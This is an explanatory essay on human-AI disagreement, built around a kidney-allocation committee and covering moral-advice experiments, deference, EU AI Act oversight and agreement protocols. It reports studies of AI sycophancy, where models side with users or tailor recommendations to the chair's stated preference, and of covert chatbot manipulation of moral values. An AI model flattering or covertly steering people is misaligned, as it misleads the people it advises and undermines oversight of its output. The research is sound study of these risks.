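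If people fail to check AI advice because checking takes too much effort, showing sources should help, because a source can make checking quicker. The result from Kim and colleagues supports this. So, to some extent, does the dermatology trial, where physicians seldom gave up a right answer if they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its advice. Sources only help people who open them, and they help with facts more than values. But some disputes about values are really about what a document says. For example, if an explanation relies on the claim that hospital policy puts expected benefit first, it can cite the paragraph for a member to read.

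None of these remedies deals directly with omissions. Park and colleagues also had language models look for the errors, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. Given a general question about errors, a model found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the intact explanations. Given a list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 79%, with the same rate of false alarms. When the instructions focused on omissions, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the intact explanations. If 40 of 100 explanations left out something important, the model with the list would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag 12 of the other 60. With the narrower instructions, it would catch 36 and wrongly flag 30.

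No one has tested whether a list would help human readers as much, but the committee could try one with little effort. Before reading the model's argument, members could write down the considerations they care about, such as years gained, time waited and dependants, then tick off each one as the argument addresses it. If "time waited" is still unticked at the end, they can see that the argument left it out without having to notice the omission unprompted.

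## Persuasion, deference and the last word when values differ

A checklist can show a committee member that the model's argument left out waiting time. But even when the argument covers everything on the list, the committee and the model may still disagree because they weigh the same considerations differently. Either side might then adopt the other's view, or the committee might overrule the model.

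### What evidence can settle

Suppose the committee and the AI also disagree about a fact, namely how many years of life Patient C would gain. The committee expects 9, but the AI now forecasts 10.5. Both expect Patient D to gain 6. C has waited one year and D has waited six. As before, the committee gives 1 point for each year waited and the AI gives 0.2.

| | Committee's weights | AI's weights |
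|---|---|---|
| Committee's forecast (C gains 9 years) | D wins by 2 | C wins by 2 |
| AI's forecast (C gains 10.5 years) | D wins by 0.5 | C wins by 3.5 |

The committee favours D by 2 points and the AI favours C by 3.5, so they are 5.5 points apart. Their different forecasts account for 1.5 of those points, and the different weights they give to waiting time account for the other 4, or 0.8 points for each of the five extra years that D has waited. If transplant records show that the AI's forecast is better, the committee should adopt it, which would reduce its preference for D to half a point. The 4-point difference would remain, because transplant records can't settle how much waiting time should count.

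Evidence can sometimes change the weight a member gives a factor, if that weight depends partly on a prediction. A member may count waiting time because she believes long waits damage patients' health, and data on the damage could change her mind. If she counts it because she thinks the people who have waited longest have the fairest claim, the same data give her no reason to change the weight. The committee should therefore find out why members chose their weights before it looks for more evidence.

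Some disagreements between models and people are partly about wording. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less willing than people to say that a patient was "at fault" for missing out on a kidney. Models and people differed less when the question was whether he was "responsible", and people answered both questions similarly.

### Agreement without shared values

Rational persuasion changes a person's view through her own assessment of the reasons. Manipulation bypasses that assessment or exploits its weaknesses, for example with a false claim or a hidden aim. A sycophantic AI instead adopts the user's view, or approves of what the user has done, whatever the merits.

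Persuasion, deception and sycophancy can each produce agreement on C and D while the person and the AI still weigh waiting time differently. If the AI points out that C would gain at least three more years than D, a member who had overlooked the size of the difference may vote for C. This is a good reason to choose C, but she may still give waiting time full weight in the next case. If the AI falsely claims that D has missed several appointments, she may vote for C without any change in her values. And if the chair mentions that she prefers D, a sycophantic model may recommend D to her and C to a chair at another hospital who prefers C. Neither chair learns how the model would weigh waiting time if it had not been told which patient the chair preferred.

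Persuasion by reasons can also produce real alignment, if the member thinks the matter over and permanently gives less weight to waiting. This alignment comes from a change in her values, not the AI's. Whether the change is an improvement depends partly on whether she would still endorse it if she knew how it came about.

### Experiments on moral advice

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave contradictory answers. They kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against, and showed each participant one of them before asking about the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a stranger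 off a bridge into its path. Because the facts of the problem are fixed, the advice could only change how participants weighed them.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that, in the bridge version of the trolley problem, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the researchers attributed the same text to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, so many must have underestimated its influence.

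The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so the effect may be smaller on people who skim. No participants judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment can't show how far each answer moved people from their starting point. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, although some decisions didn't change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

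Later experiments used conversations and checked whether the effect lasted. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned from either duties or overall consequences, then judged the dilemma again. Each version strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other about the same. The two groups then differed by 0.9 to 1 standard deviations on each inclination, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the principles. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their answers.

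Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested something closer to manipulation. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then talked with a chatbot that had been instructed, without their knowledge, to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. On a nine-point scale, high ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 participants had given any.

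The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so some of this change could have happened anyway, because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them. Average ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations about other acts, but high and low ratings could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The researchers say their further analyses rule this explanation out.

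*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 18,978 conversations. In its first experiment, people rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. Debaters who later trained against the AI were still less persuasive. They matched it only when it was restricted to their message length and writing speed.

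That restriction cut the number of checkable claims in the AI's conversations from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, but a committee member who needed two minutes to check each of 37 claims would spend 74 minutes checking them.

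This makes it hard to say whether the AI persuaded people with reasons, because it gave them many considerations that they had little chance to assess. Opinions about policy also mix facts and values, so participants may have changed their beliefs about what a policy would do without changing their values. The study instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a kidney committee would ask it for advice.

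In another experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on policy opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so the two-week effects in the smaller studies may not be permanent. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, also found that people often moved back towards their original choices when they received different advice. But the committee votes soon after it hears the argument, so an effect that fades in a month could still change who gets the kidney.

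### Why high ratings do not show correct advice

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

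Raters had no answer key, so a high score for moral correctness means that the advice seemed correct to them. If most raters gave waiting time too little weight, they would tend to give higher marks to advice with the same fault. The ratings are at best indirect evidence that the advice fits the raters' values, and even that is uncertain because raters may reward good writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-4's more highly. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the model's style explains its advantage.

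*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that participants who had seen how good an AI's advice was preferred it to human advice in 47% of dilemmas when they knew its source, and in 53.7% when they didn't. Disclosing the source doesn't change how correct the advice is, so such comparisons must partly measure something other than correctness.

### An AI that takes the user's side

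*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models approved of users' actions or plans 49% more often than people did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum, and the researchers chose only posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The human rate was zero by design, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people, but 51% is still a high rate of approval for conduct that other users had condemned.

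The models included GPT-4o, which newer systems have since replaced, but the problem may persist. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 still affirmed users' actions far more often than human advisers did.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than people who talked to the other version. No comparison group went without an AI conversation, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic version making people doubt themselves. In separate experiments with written scenarios, sycophantic replies had the same effect whether participants thought an AI or a person had written them.

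Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and placed more trust in the AI that gave them. If developers train models on such ratings, they may reward sycophancy without intending to. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. A chair who favours D might similarly get a thoughtful discussion of D's long wait and very little about C.

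The committee can test for this as with the postcode, by changing only a note that says which patient the chair prefers. If the recommendation changes to match the note, the model's agreement with the chair is no evidence that she is right, and the committee should leave members' opinions out of its requests.

### Adopting a moral view on another's word

If the model does not echo the committee, a member may be tempted to take its word. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many distrust it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) surveys the objections. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so, but not odd to take a physicist's word about states of matter. Some philosophers argue that moral deference limits moral growth, and others that it is inauthentic or lacks virtue.

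One version of the pessimist's argument runs as follows:

1. A good moral agent does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and understands those reasons.
2. Someone who adopts a moral view only on another's word does not gain that understanding.
3. If she does this regularly, she also gets less practice at judging for herself.
4. So she should not adopt moral views on another's word when she could work them out herself.

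The most direct reply is that Patients C and D need a fair decision more than a committee with admirable understanding. If a member refuses to defer to a colleague who judges such cases better, she puts her own integrity ahead of the patients' interests. But this assumes she can tell who judges better. Experiments can show that a physicist is reliable, but no outcome shows who gives waiting time the right weight. If she has thought over many past cases and found that her colleague was usually right, that is some evidence, but it comes from her own later judgement, which she must already trust to some extent.

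A more modest reply is that deference can be partial, even if the premises are accepted. If a colleague she respects favours C, the member can treat that as a sign that she may have missed something, and look again. She still decides for reasons she understands. When the committee has no time for this, a fourth person's judgement may be the best guide available, and the pessimist's conclusion already allows for cases the member can't work out herself.

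The premises about understanding and practice are the same when the adviser is an AI, but the case for deference is harder to defend because it requires a reliable adviser. Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to a language model is particularly inappropriate because the model produces likely text without concern for truth. This can't be the whole objection, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either and people reasonably rely on it, but they can check a thermometer. Better reasons for caution are that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the trolley problem and that its successors are sycophantic, so a member who defers to one of them may only be deferring to a better-written version of her own first opinion.

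But the member can get further reasons and answers to her objections from a model for as long as she likes, which a busy colleague may not provide. She can weigh these reasons even if she has no grounds to trust their source, so in principle she has less need to defer to an AI than to a colleague.

It is unclear whether people use an AI's argument to judge its advice. In a follow-up experiment with 1,269 participants, Krügel and colleagues removed the argument from ChatGPT's advice, leaving only the recommendation. With the argument, 70% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without it, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the argument made no reliable difference. Yet among people who followed the advice, those who saw the argument found the advice more plausible (4.3 against 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6).

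Landes and colleagues tested how advice affects people's judgements about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when someone online would pay $300. In their first study, advice moved judgements by about 13 points on a 100-point scale whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or a philosopher, even though they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In the second, some of the 490 participants first received absurd advice from the AI, such as using interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. The AI's later advice about the dilemma influenced them as much as it influenced participants who had first received good advice. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, while absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive.

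The researchers conclude that people defer to each piece of advice that seems good enough, whatever the adviser's record. But the dilemma is so familiar that someone who reads "keep your promise to your uncle" can supply the reasons herself. A recommendation without reasons might work by reminding her of what she already believes. These experiments can't distinguish this from deference, and the result might be different in a kidney case, where the reasons are less familiar.

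### Reasoning from a person's own values

Some philosophers want an AI that helps people apply their own values. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of proposals for such "artificial moral assistants". At one extreme, the AI works out what is right in the person's place. In a less drastic proposal by Savulescu, Maslen and Giubilini, the user supplies moral principles and the AI recommends how best to follow them in a particular case.

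Suppose a member says that a year of waiting counts as much as a year gained, but votes for C. The assistant would point out that, under the committee's original forecast, her weights favour D by 12 points to 10. She could change her vote, change her weights or name a consideration that the weights leave out. The assistant would not need its own view about waiting time to do this.

Galatolo and colleagues object that such an assistant could become an echo chamber. It would help a member with a grudge against people who drink to apply that grudge consistently. The designers could forbid some principles, but they would then be taking a moral position themselves. The member might also think very little if the assistant just told her what her principles imply. Lara and Deckers therefore proposed a Socratic assistant, which would offer considerations and reason with her but leave the conclusion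 to her. Its questions could still steer her toward C if, for example, it asked three about years gained and none about waiting.

Committees face a further problem because their members hold different principles. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she scored how strongly four duties applied to each possible response and chose the right response. The program then derived a rule to predict her advice in new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so a committee would need one assistant for each member or would have to agree on its principles first.

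Galatolo and colleagues tested whether language models could do such a job. In their benchmark, models must turn abstract values, such as loyalty, into rules for a specific situation and judge possible actions by whether their likely consequences fit those rules. Openly available models varied considerably and had persistent weaknesses in abductive reasoning (inferring the explanation that best fits the facts). Since the benchmark tests only the models, it doesn't show whether people reason better with their help. Researchers could find out by asking people how much weight they give each value, giving half of them an assistant, and later having everyone decide new cases alone. The assistant would have helped if its users' choices fitted their own weights better than the other group's choices fitted theirs, and if the users' weights had not drifted towards the model's.

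### Who should have the last word

Many people would give the final decision to the committee however good the AI's advice is. One reason is that the committee can be held responsible. It can answer to D's family for not giving him the kidney, and it can lose its authority if it decided badly. A model can produce an explanation but cannot be held to account in this way. Another reason is legitimacy. People who disagree about values may still accept a decision from a body with public rules and replaceable members, and a high score on a moral reasoning test does not give a model that legitimacy.

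People also need to be able to correct mistakes, including changes in an AI's values that nobody chose. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If a hospital let such a model allocate kidneys, a software update could change who receives them without anyone at the hospital approving the change.

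These reasons support letting people control the weights and reverse decisions more clearly than they support requiring a person to sign off on every case. Hospital managers could take responsibility for a program they had chosen and tested, and a legislature could authorise its use. Reviewing each case adds protection only if the reviewers notice mistakes.

A committee can sign off on recommendations that its members would reject if they thought them through. Suppose an AI makes 200 recommendations a year about patients, and 20 of them are ones the committee would reject on reflection. If members accept wrong advice about as often as the chatbot users in Shaw and Nave's first experiment did, they will approve roughly 16 of the 20. The sign-off may even make things worse for the patients affected, because the record will show that people considered their cases and decided against them.

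Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people recommendations to decide on, as the kidney model does. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

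Awareness may not protect people from an AI's influence. In the first trolley experiment, the advice influenced even the participants who knew that a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its effect. Article 14 also requires that people be able to override a system, but this doesn't guarantee that they will do so when they should. A low override rate would not show whether a committee's oversight was effective, because most of the recommendations might fit its weights. The hospital could test this by adding invented cases in which the AI's recommendation clearly conflicts with those weights, and counting how many of these recommendations the members reject. If the members miss most of the conflicts, the hospital could give them fewer cases and more time for each.

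## How exchanging reasons can bring a person and an AI to agree

Whoever can override a model can win a disagreement with it even when the model is right. If the committee and the model disagree about a forecast, each may have evidence that the other lacks, and exchanging it could bring them to the same answer for good reasons. Economists and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which such exchanges must end in agreement, but their results don't apply easily to disagreements about values.

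### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly keep different estimates of the same quantity, even if they have seen different evidence. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) build on this theorem in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*.

Suppose a doctor and an AI both have the results of 80 past transplants, which fall into four equal groups.

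| Blood test | Scan | Transplants | Kidney still working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Good | Poor | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Poor | Good | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Poor | Poor | 20 | 2 (10%) |

A new patient has a good blood test, which only the doctor has seen, and a poor scan, which only the AI has seen. The doctor estimates a 70% chance that the kidney will keep working, because 28 of the 40 kidneys with a good blood test did. The AI estimates 30%, because 12 of the 40 kidneys with a poor scan did.

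The doctor and the AI reach the same estimate without mentioning the blood test or the scan. The doctor states her estimate first. She would have said 30% after a poor blood test, so the AI can infer that the test was good, and it revises its estimate to 50%. A good scan would have taken the AI to 90% at this point, so the doctor can infer that the scan was poor, and she moves to 50% too.

The doctor and the AI have done more than average their estimates. If both results had been good, each would have started at 70% and ended at 90%, whereas averaging would have left them at 70%.

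To see why a disagreement can't last in general, suppose the doctor's estimate stays at 70% and the AI's at 30%. Each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on, which economists call common knowledge. Now take all the cases that fit what they both openly know. If the doctor would say 70% in all of these cases and the AI would say 30% in all of them, then both 70% and 30% of the same kidneys must keep working, which is impossible.

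### Which assumptions fail

The theorem needs several assumptions, and a doctor and a language model meet few of them.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a doctor and a language model? |
|---|---|
| They start with the same beliefs, and these are correct | No. One learned from training and patients, the other from text |
| They draw every correct inference from each message | No. People cling to their views, and models may drift towards the user's |
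| Each knows what the other would have said given different evidence | Rarely. A doctor can't tell what a model would have said after a good scan |
| They report their estimates honestly | Not always. A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is right |
| Their estimates are common knowledge | Roughly, if both state them openly |
| They are estimating the same quantity | Yes for transplant survival, but not for how much waiting should count |

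Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers identical starting beliefs unlikely even between two people. He suggests that models trained mostly on human writing may start fairly close to people on average, but this is a guess. If a doctor and a model still disagree after a long exchange, they may have started from different beliefs, so the theorem doesn't show that either has reasoned badly about the patient.

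### Replacing perfect rationality with calibration

Collina and colleagues wanted a version of the theorem that real systems could satisfy. In their set-up, a person and a model work through a long series of cases. The model gives an estimate between 0 and 1, the person replies with hers, and they alternate until their estimates differ by at most a chosen amount ε. They then learn the outcome and move to the next case.

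Both parties must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration, but neither has to be perfectly rational. For the model to satisfy it, 70% of the kidneys must have kept working among all the cases in which the doctor said 50% and the model replied 70%, and the same must hold for every other pair of numbers at every round. The doctor must meet the same condition when she replies to the model. This is much easier to achieve than ideal reasoning because only the latest two estimates count. The researchers also give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies the condition.

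If both parties are calibrated in this way over enough cases, then in a share 1 − δ of the cases they come within ε of each other after at most

1/(ε²δ) rounds,

where each round is one message. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000. In other words, the doctor and the model come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases after at most 1,000 messages.

The number of rounds is limited because disagreement between calibrated parties improves accuracy. Researchers often measure a forecast's error by squaring its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the kidney works and 0 if it doesn't. In the cases where the doctor said 50% and the model said 70%, the doctor's average squared error is 0.25 and the model's is 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between their estimates. So whenever a new estimate differs from the last one by more than ε, it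 reduces the average error in those cases by more than ε². While at least a share δ of cases remain unsettled, the average error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ per round. That error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

The same argument lowers the limit from 1,000 rounds to about 250, because a calibrated forecaster's average squared error can't exceed 0.25.

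An upper bound rules out endless disagreement under the stated conditions, but it doesn't predict how long a real conversation will take. The doctor and the AI with the two test results needed three messages. The bound also doesn't show that a particular doctor is calibrated. The figure of 1,000 assumes an unlimited supply of cases. When the supply is finite, the paper gives a limit of 2,000 rounds, and its method requires a number of cases proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³). At ε = δ = 0.1 that is a billion cases, far more than a transplant unit would ever see, before multiplying by a constant that the paper doesn't specify.

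The doctor and the model could also agree quickly without the doctor contributing anything. If the model is calibrated and she always repeats its estimate, she is calibrated too, and they agree after two messages. The paper's guarantee of greater accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it compares the final estimates with the model's opening estimate and the doctor's first reply, which she gives after seeing the model's number. It doesn't compare them with the estimate she would have made alone. A sycophantic model that repeated a calibrated doctor's estimates would agree with her just as quickly.

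### How both parties can agree and be wrong

Even if neither copies the other, two calibrated parties can agree without using all their evidence. Suppose kidneys and patients each come in ten equally common types, and each type of kidney is certain to fail in a different type of patient and certain to work in the other nine. The doctor knows only the patient's type, and the AI knows only the kidney's. Each gives the transplant a 90% chance of success, so they agree immediately, and repeating their estimates changes nothing. But in one case in ten the types are incompatible, and both have given a 90% chance of success to a transplant that is certain to fail.

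*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example of this kind. Two people each see one of two random bits, and the outcome depends on whether the bits differ. Both put the chance of the outcome at 50%, although they would be certain if they shared their bits.

The blood test and the scan were each informative alone, but the kidney's type is useless without the patient's. Roughly, two pieces of evidence are substitutes if having one never makes the other more valuable, and complements if it does. According to *Collaborative Prediction*, Frongillo and colleagues (2023) used a condition of this kind to show that when ideal reasoners with substitutable evidence agree, they reach the same estimate as if they had pooled it.

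Collina, Gupta and colleagues replace this with a weaker condition. If a forecast using everyone's evidence would beat one that gives every case in a group the group's average, then some forecast using only one party's evidence must also beat the average, even if only slightly. This must hold for any group of cases, including those in which the doctor and the AI have settled on 70%. If their combined evidence could improve on 70% in these cases, then at least one of them could improve on it alone. So if each has already made the best use of its own evidence, pooling their evidence would not improve the forecast. The ten types violate the condition, because neither the doctor nor the AI can do better than 90% alone.

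The researchers also prove, without this condition, that once ideal reasoners agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of all their evidence. For the blood test and the scan, this is as accurate as pooling their evidence, because each result moves the chance of success up or down by 20 points regardless of the other. For the ten types, the result guarantees little, because no weighted sum can detect a clash.

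If the AI told the doctor the kidney's type, she would know at once whether the transplant would fail. This is the clearest advantage of exchanging reasons instead of estimates, but the doctor must be able to understand the reason. The protocols deal with evidence that one side can't easily pass on, such as a patient's demeanour, or records the law forbids a hospital to share.

### Verdicts, probabilities and full explanations

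People and models often state only a verdict, which conveys even less than an estimate. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In a medical version of the paper's example, the doctor's first test result raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. The AI's evidence lowers it to 55%. The doctor has another result that lowers it to 45%, but she can interpret that result only in light of the AI's evidence.

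If they exchange probabilities, they reach 45% and decide against the transplant. If they exchange only "yes" or "no", the doctor says yes. The AI's evidence isn't strong enough to change that answer, so it also says yes, and the doctor never finds out that it had evidence against the transplant. She can't interpret her second result without knowing this, so she says yes again. With the strengths of evidence in this example, exchanging only these answers leads to the wrong decision in a quarter of cases.

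The researchers then tested whether language models could pool private information. Two copies of a model each got a map of a six-by-six maze with half the squares hidden, so that the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies took turns sending messages over four rounds before choosing a move, and solved a maze only if they got every move right. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three smaller models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano) on 30 mazes, ten times each.

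When the models stated probabilities instead of proposing moves, only GPT-4.1-mini did better, and only slightly. The other three did about the same or worse. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, each model's success rate was at least twice as high with corrected probabilities as with uncorrected ones.

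The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so part of that gain came from simply discouraging the other two moves rather than from better communication. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that did only this worked about as well as the trained program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that the corrected probabilities contained some further information.

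Longer messages worked worst. When two of the models received their partner's whole response, including any reasoning, they solved almost no mazes, although one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85% when it had the complete map. So a model can receive a message containing useful reasons and still fail to combine them with its own evidence. Solving mazes is very different from practising medicine, and a doctor may be better than a small model at picking out what matters in a long message. But the committee shouldn't assume that a model has taken a page of clinical notes into account just because someone pasted it into the chat.

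In a separate test, the researchers trained small models on the mazes, then distorted their messages by exaggerating their confidence and pulling each estimate towards the partner's last one, as sycophancy might. Performance got worse with every round of conversation. Correcting each estimate using the partner's previous one recovered nearly all of the lost performance. A hospital could try the same correction on survival forecasts if it recorded what the doctor and the model said in turn and how each transplant went.

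### Discussing a decision factor by factor

No people took part in the maze experiments. In an early test with people, Ma and colleagues tried out their system, in which a person and an AI discuss graduate admissions one factor at a time. The 153 participants had been admitted to US graduate programmes. Some decided alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation of how much each factor had contributed, and the rest used the discussion system.

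Two programs worked together in the discussion. A simple statistical model made the forecasts, while GPT-3.5-turbo handled the conversation and scored the participant's arguments from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. The AI then revised its opinion on the factor using a weighted average:

new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S),

where U is the AI's uncertainty and S the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of an offer, and the participant thinks they subtract 5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the AI moves to +4, halfway between them. The doctor and the AI in Aumann's theorem move because each number reveals evidence, and they can both end up at 90% after starting at 70%. A weighted average always stays between the two opinions.

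Each participant judged four applicants, whom the researchers had chosen because both people and the AI found them hard to judge. The AI was right about half the time.

| | With discussion | With ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Accepted right advice | 68% | 71% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 47% | 65% |
| Discrimination (points) | 21 | 6 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

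People who discussed the applications rejected more of the wrong advice than people given ordinary explanations, and accepted nearly as much of the right advice. They were significantly more accurate than that group, but not significantly more accurate than people who decided alone. The rates for accepting right advice and the discrimination scores are calculated from the paper's reliance figures.

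Discussion made people agree with the AI less. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the median shift was 0.085 with discussion and 0.538 with ordinary explanations. Participants also trusted the AI less after discussing the cases with it. The AI was wrong half the time, so relying on it less was an improvement. A hospital that judged such a system by how often doctors agreed with it would have preferred the less accurate version.

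The benefit of discussion might be much smaller with a more accurate AI. Across its whole test set, the AI was right 80% of the time. If people had accepted right and wrong advice on that set at the same rates as they did in the study, they would have scored about 65% with discussion and 64% with ordinary explanations. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%. People might behave differently with easier cases, and the researchers caution against assuming that their result holds for a more accurate AI.

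It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. Participants in the discussion group spent seven times as long on each decision and had to give a view on every factor before seeing the AI's. No group did this without the conversation, so the extra thought may explain much of the gain.

The most useful result for the kidney committee may be that 15 of the 48 people in the discussion group noticed a bias in the AI's weights. The AI gave applicants from the United States an extra 11 points and took 4 points from applicants from Asia. One participant asked why an applicant's country should matter. Going through the factors one at a time made it easy to object to a single weight, as a committee member might object to the weight on waiting time.

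Participants found the AI's changes of opinion harder to interpret. Some thought it gave in too easily, others thought it didn't give in enough, and 13 didn't understand why or how it had changed. One wondered whether it had changed because of what he said or because its designers had programmed it to respond that way, and both were true, since the formula changed the AI's opinion in response to what he said.

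Current models are far better at conversation than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the experiments described earlier suggest that this doesn't guarantee a useful exchange. Physicians didn't use many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations, and ChatGPT-5.5 adjusted its advice on charity donations to suit the user.

### How the cost grows with more tasks and more parties

A committee and a model need to agree on more than one forecast. Nayebi studied how much communication this takes when several parties must agree on several tasks and start with different beliefs. Let N be the number of parties, M the number of tasks, and D the largest number of possible situations in any task. Ideal reasoners can reach agreement after a number of messages that grows no faster than

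MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With two parties and one task, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The second term is 10,000 when ε = δ = 0.1, but D can be far larger. For example, a patient's file with just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible versions.

Nayebi also proves that, for some problems, any method of reaching agreement needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε). Doubling the number of tasks (M) doubles this lower bound, and doubling the number of parties (N) quadruples it. If eight committee members and an AI all have to agree with one another, N² is 81, compared with 4 for one member and an AI.

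He concludes that aligning AI with people over very many tasks can be impractical even if everyone cooperates. The lower bound supports this for the number of tasks and parties, but it doesn't include D, the number of possible situations. D appears only in the upper bound, so a better method might not depend on it.

The upper bounds are much larger for reasoners with limited computing power, and they grow exponentially with D. In one example, two such reasoners have to imitate ideal ones only roughly, so a yes-or-no test of their messages may give "yes" up to 50 percentage points more or less often than it would for ideal reasoners. Nayebi calculates that they might need a number of steps with about 26 billion digits, even for a task with only one possible situation. This bound is too loose to show how hard agreement is, because with one possible situation there is nothing to be uncertain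 about, and the two could agree without exchanging a message.

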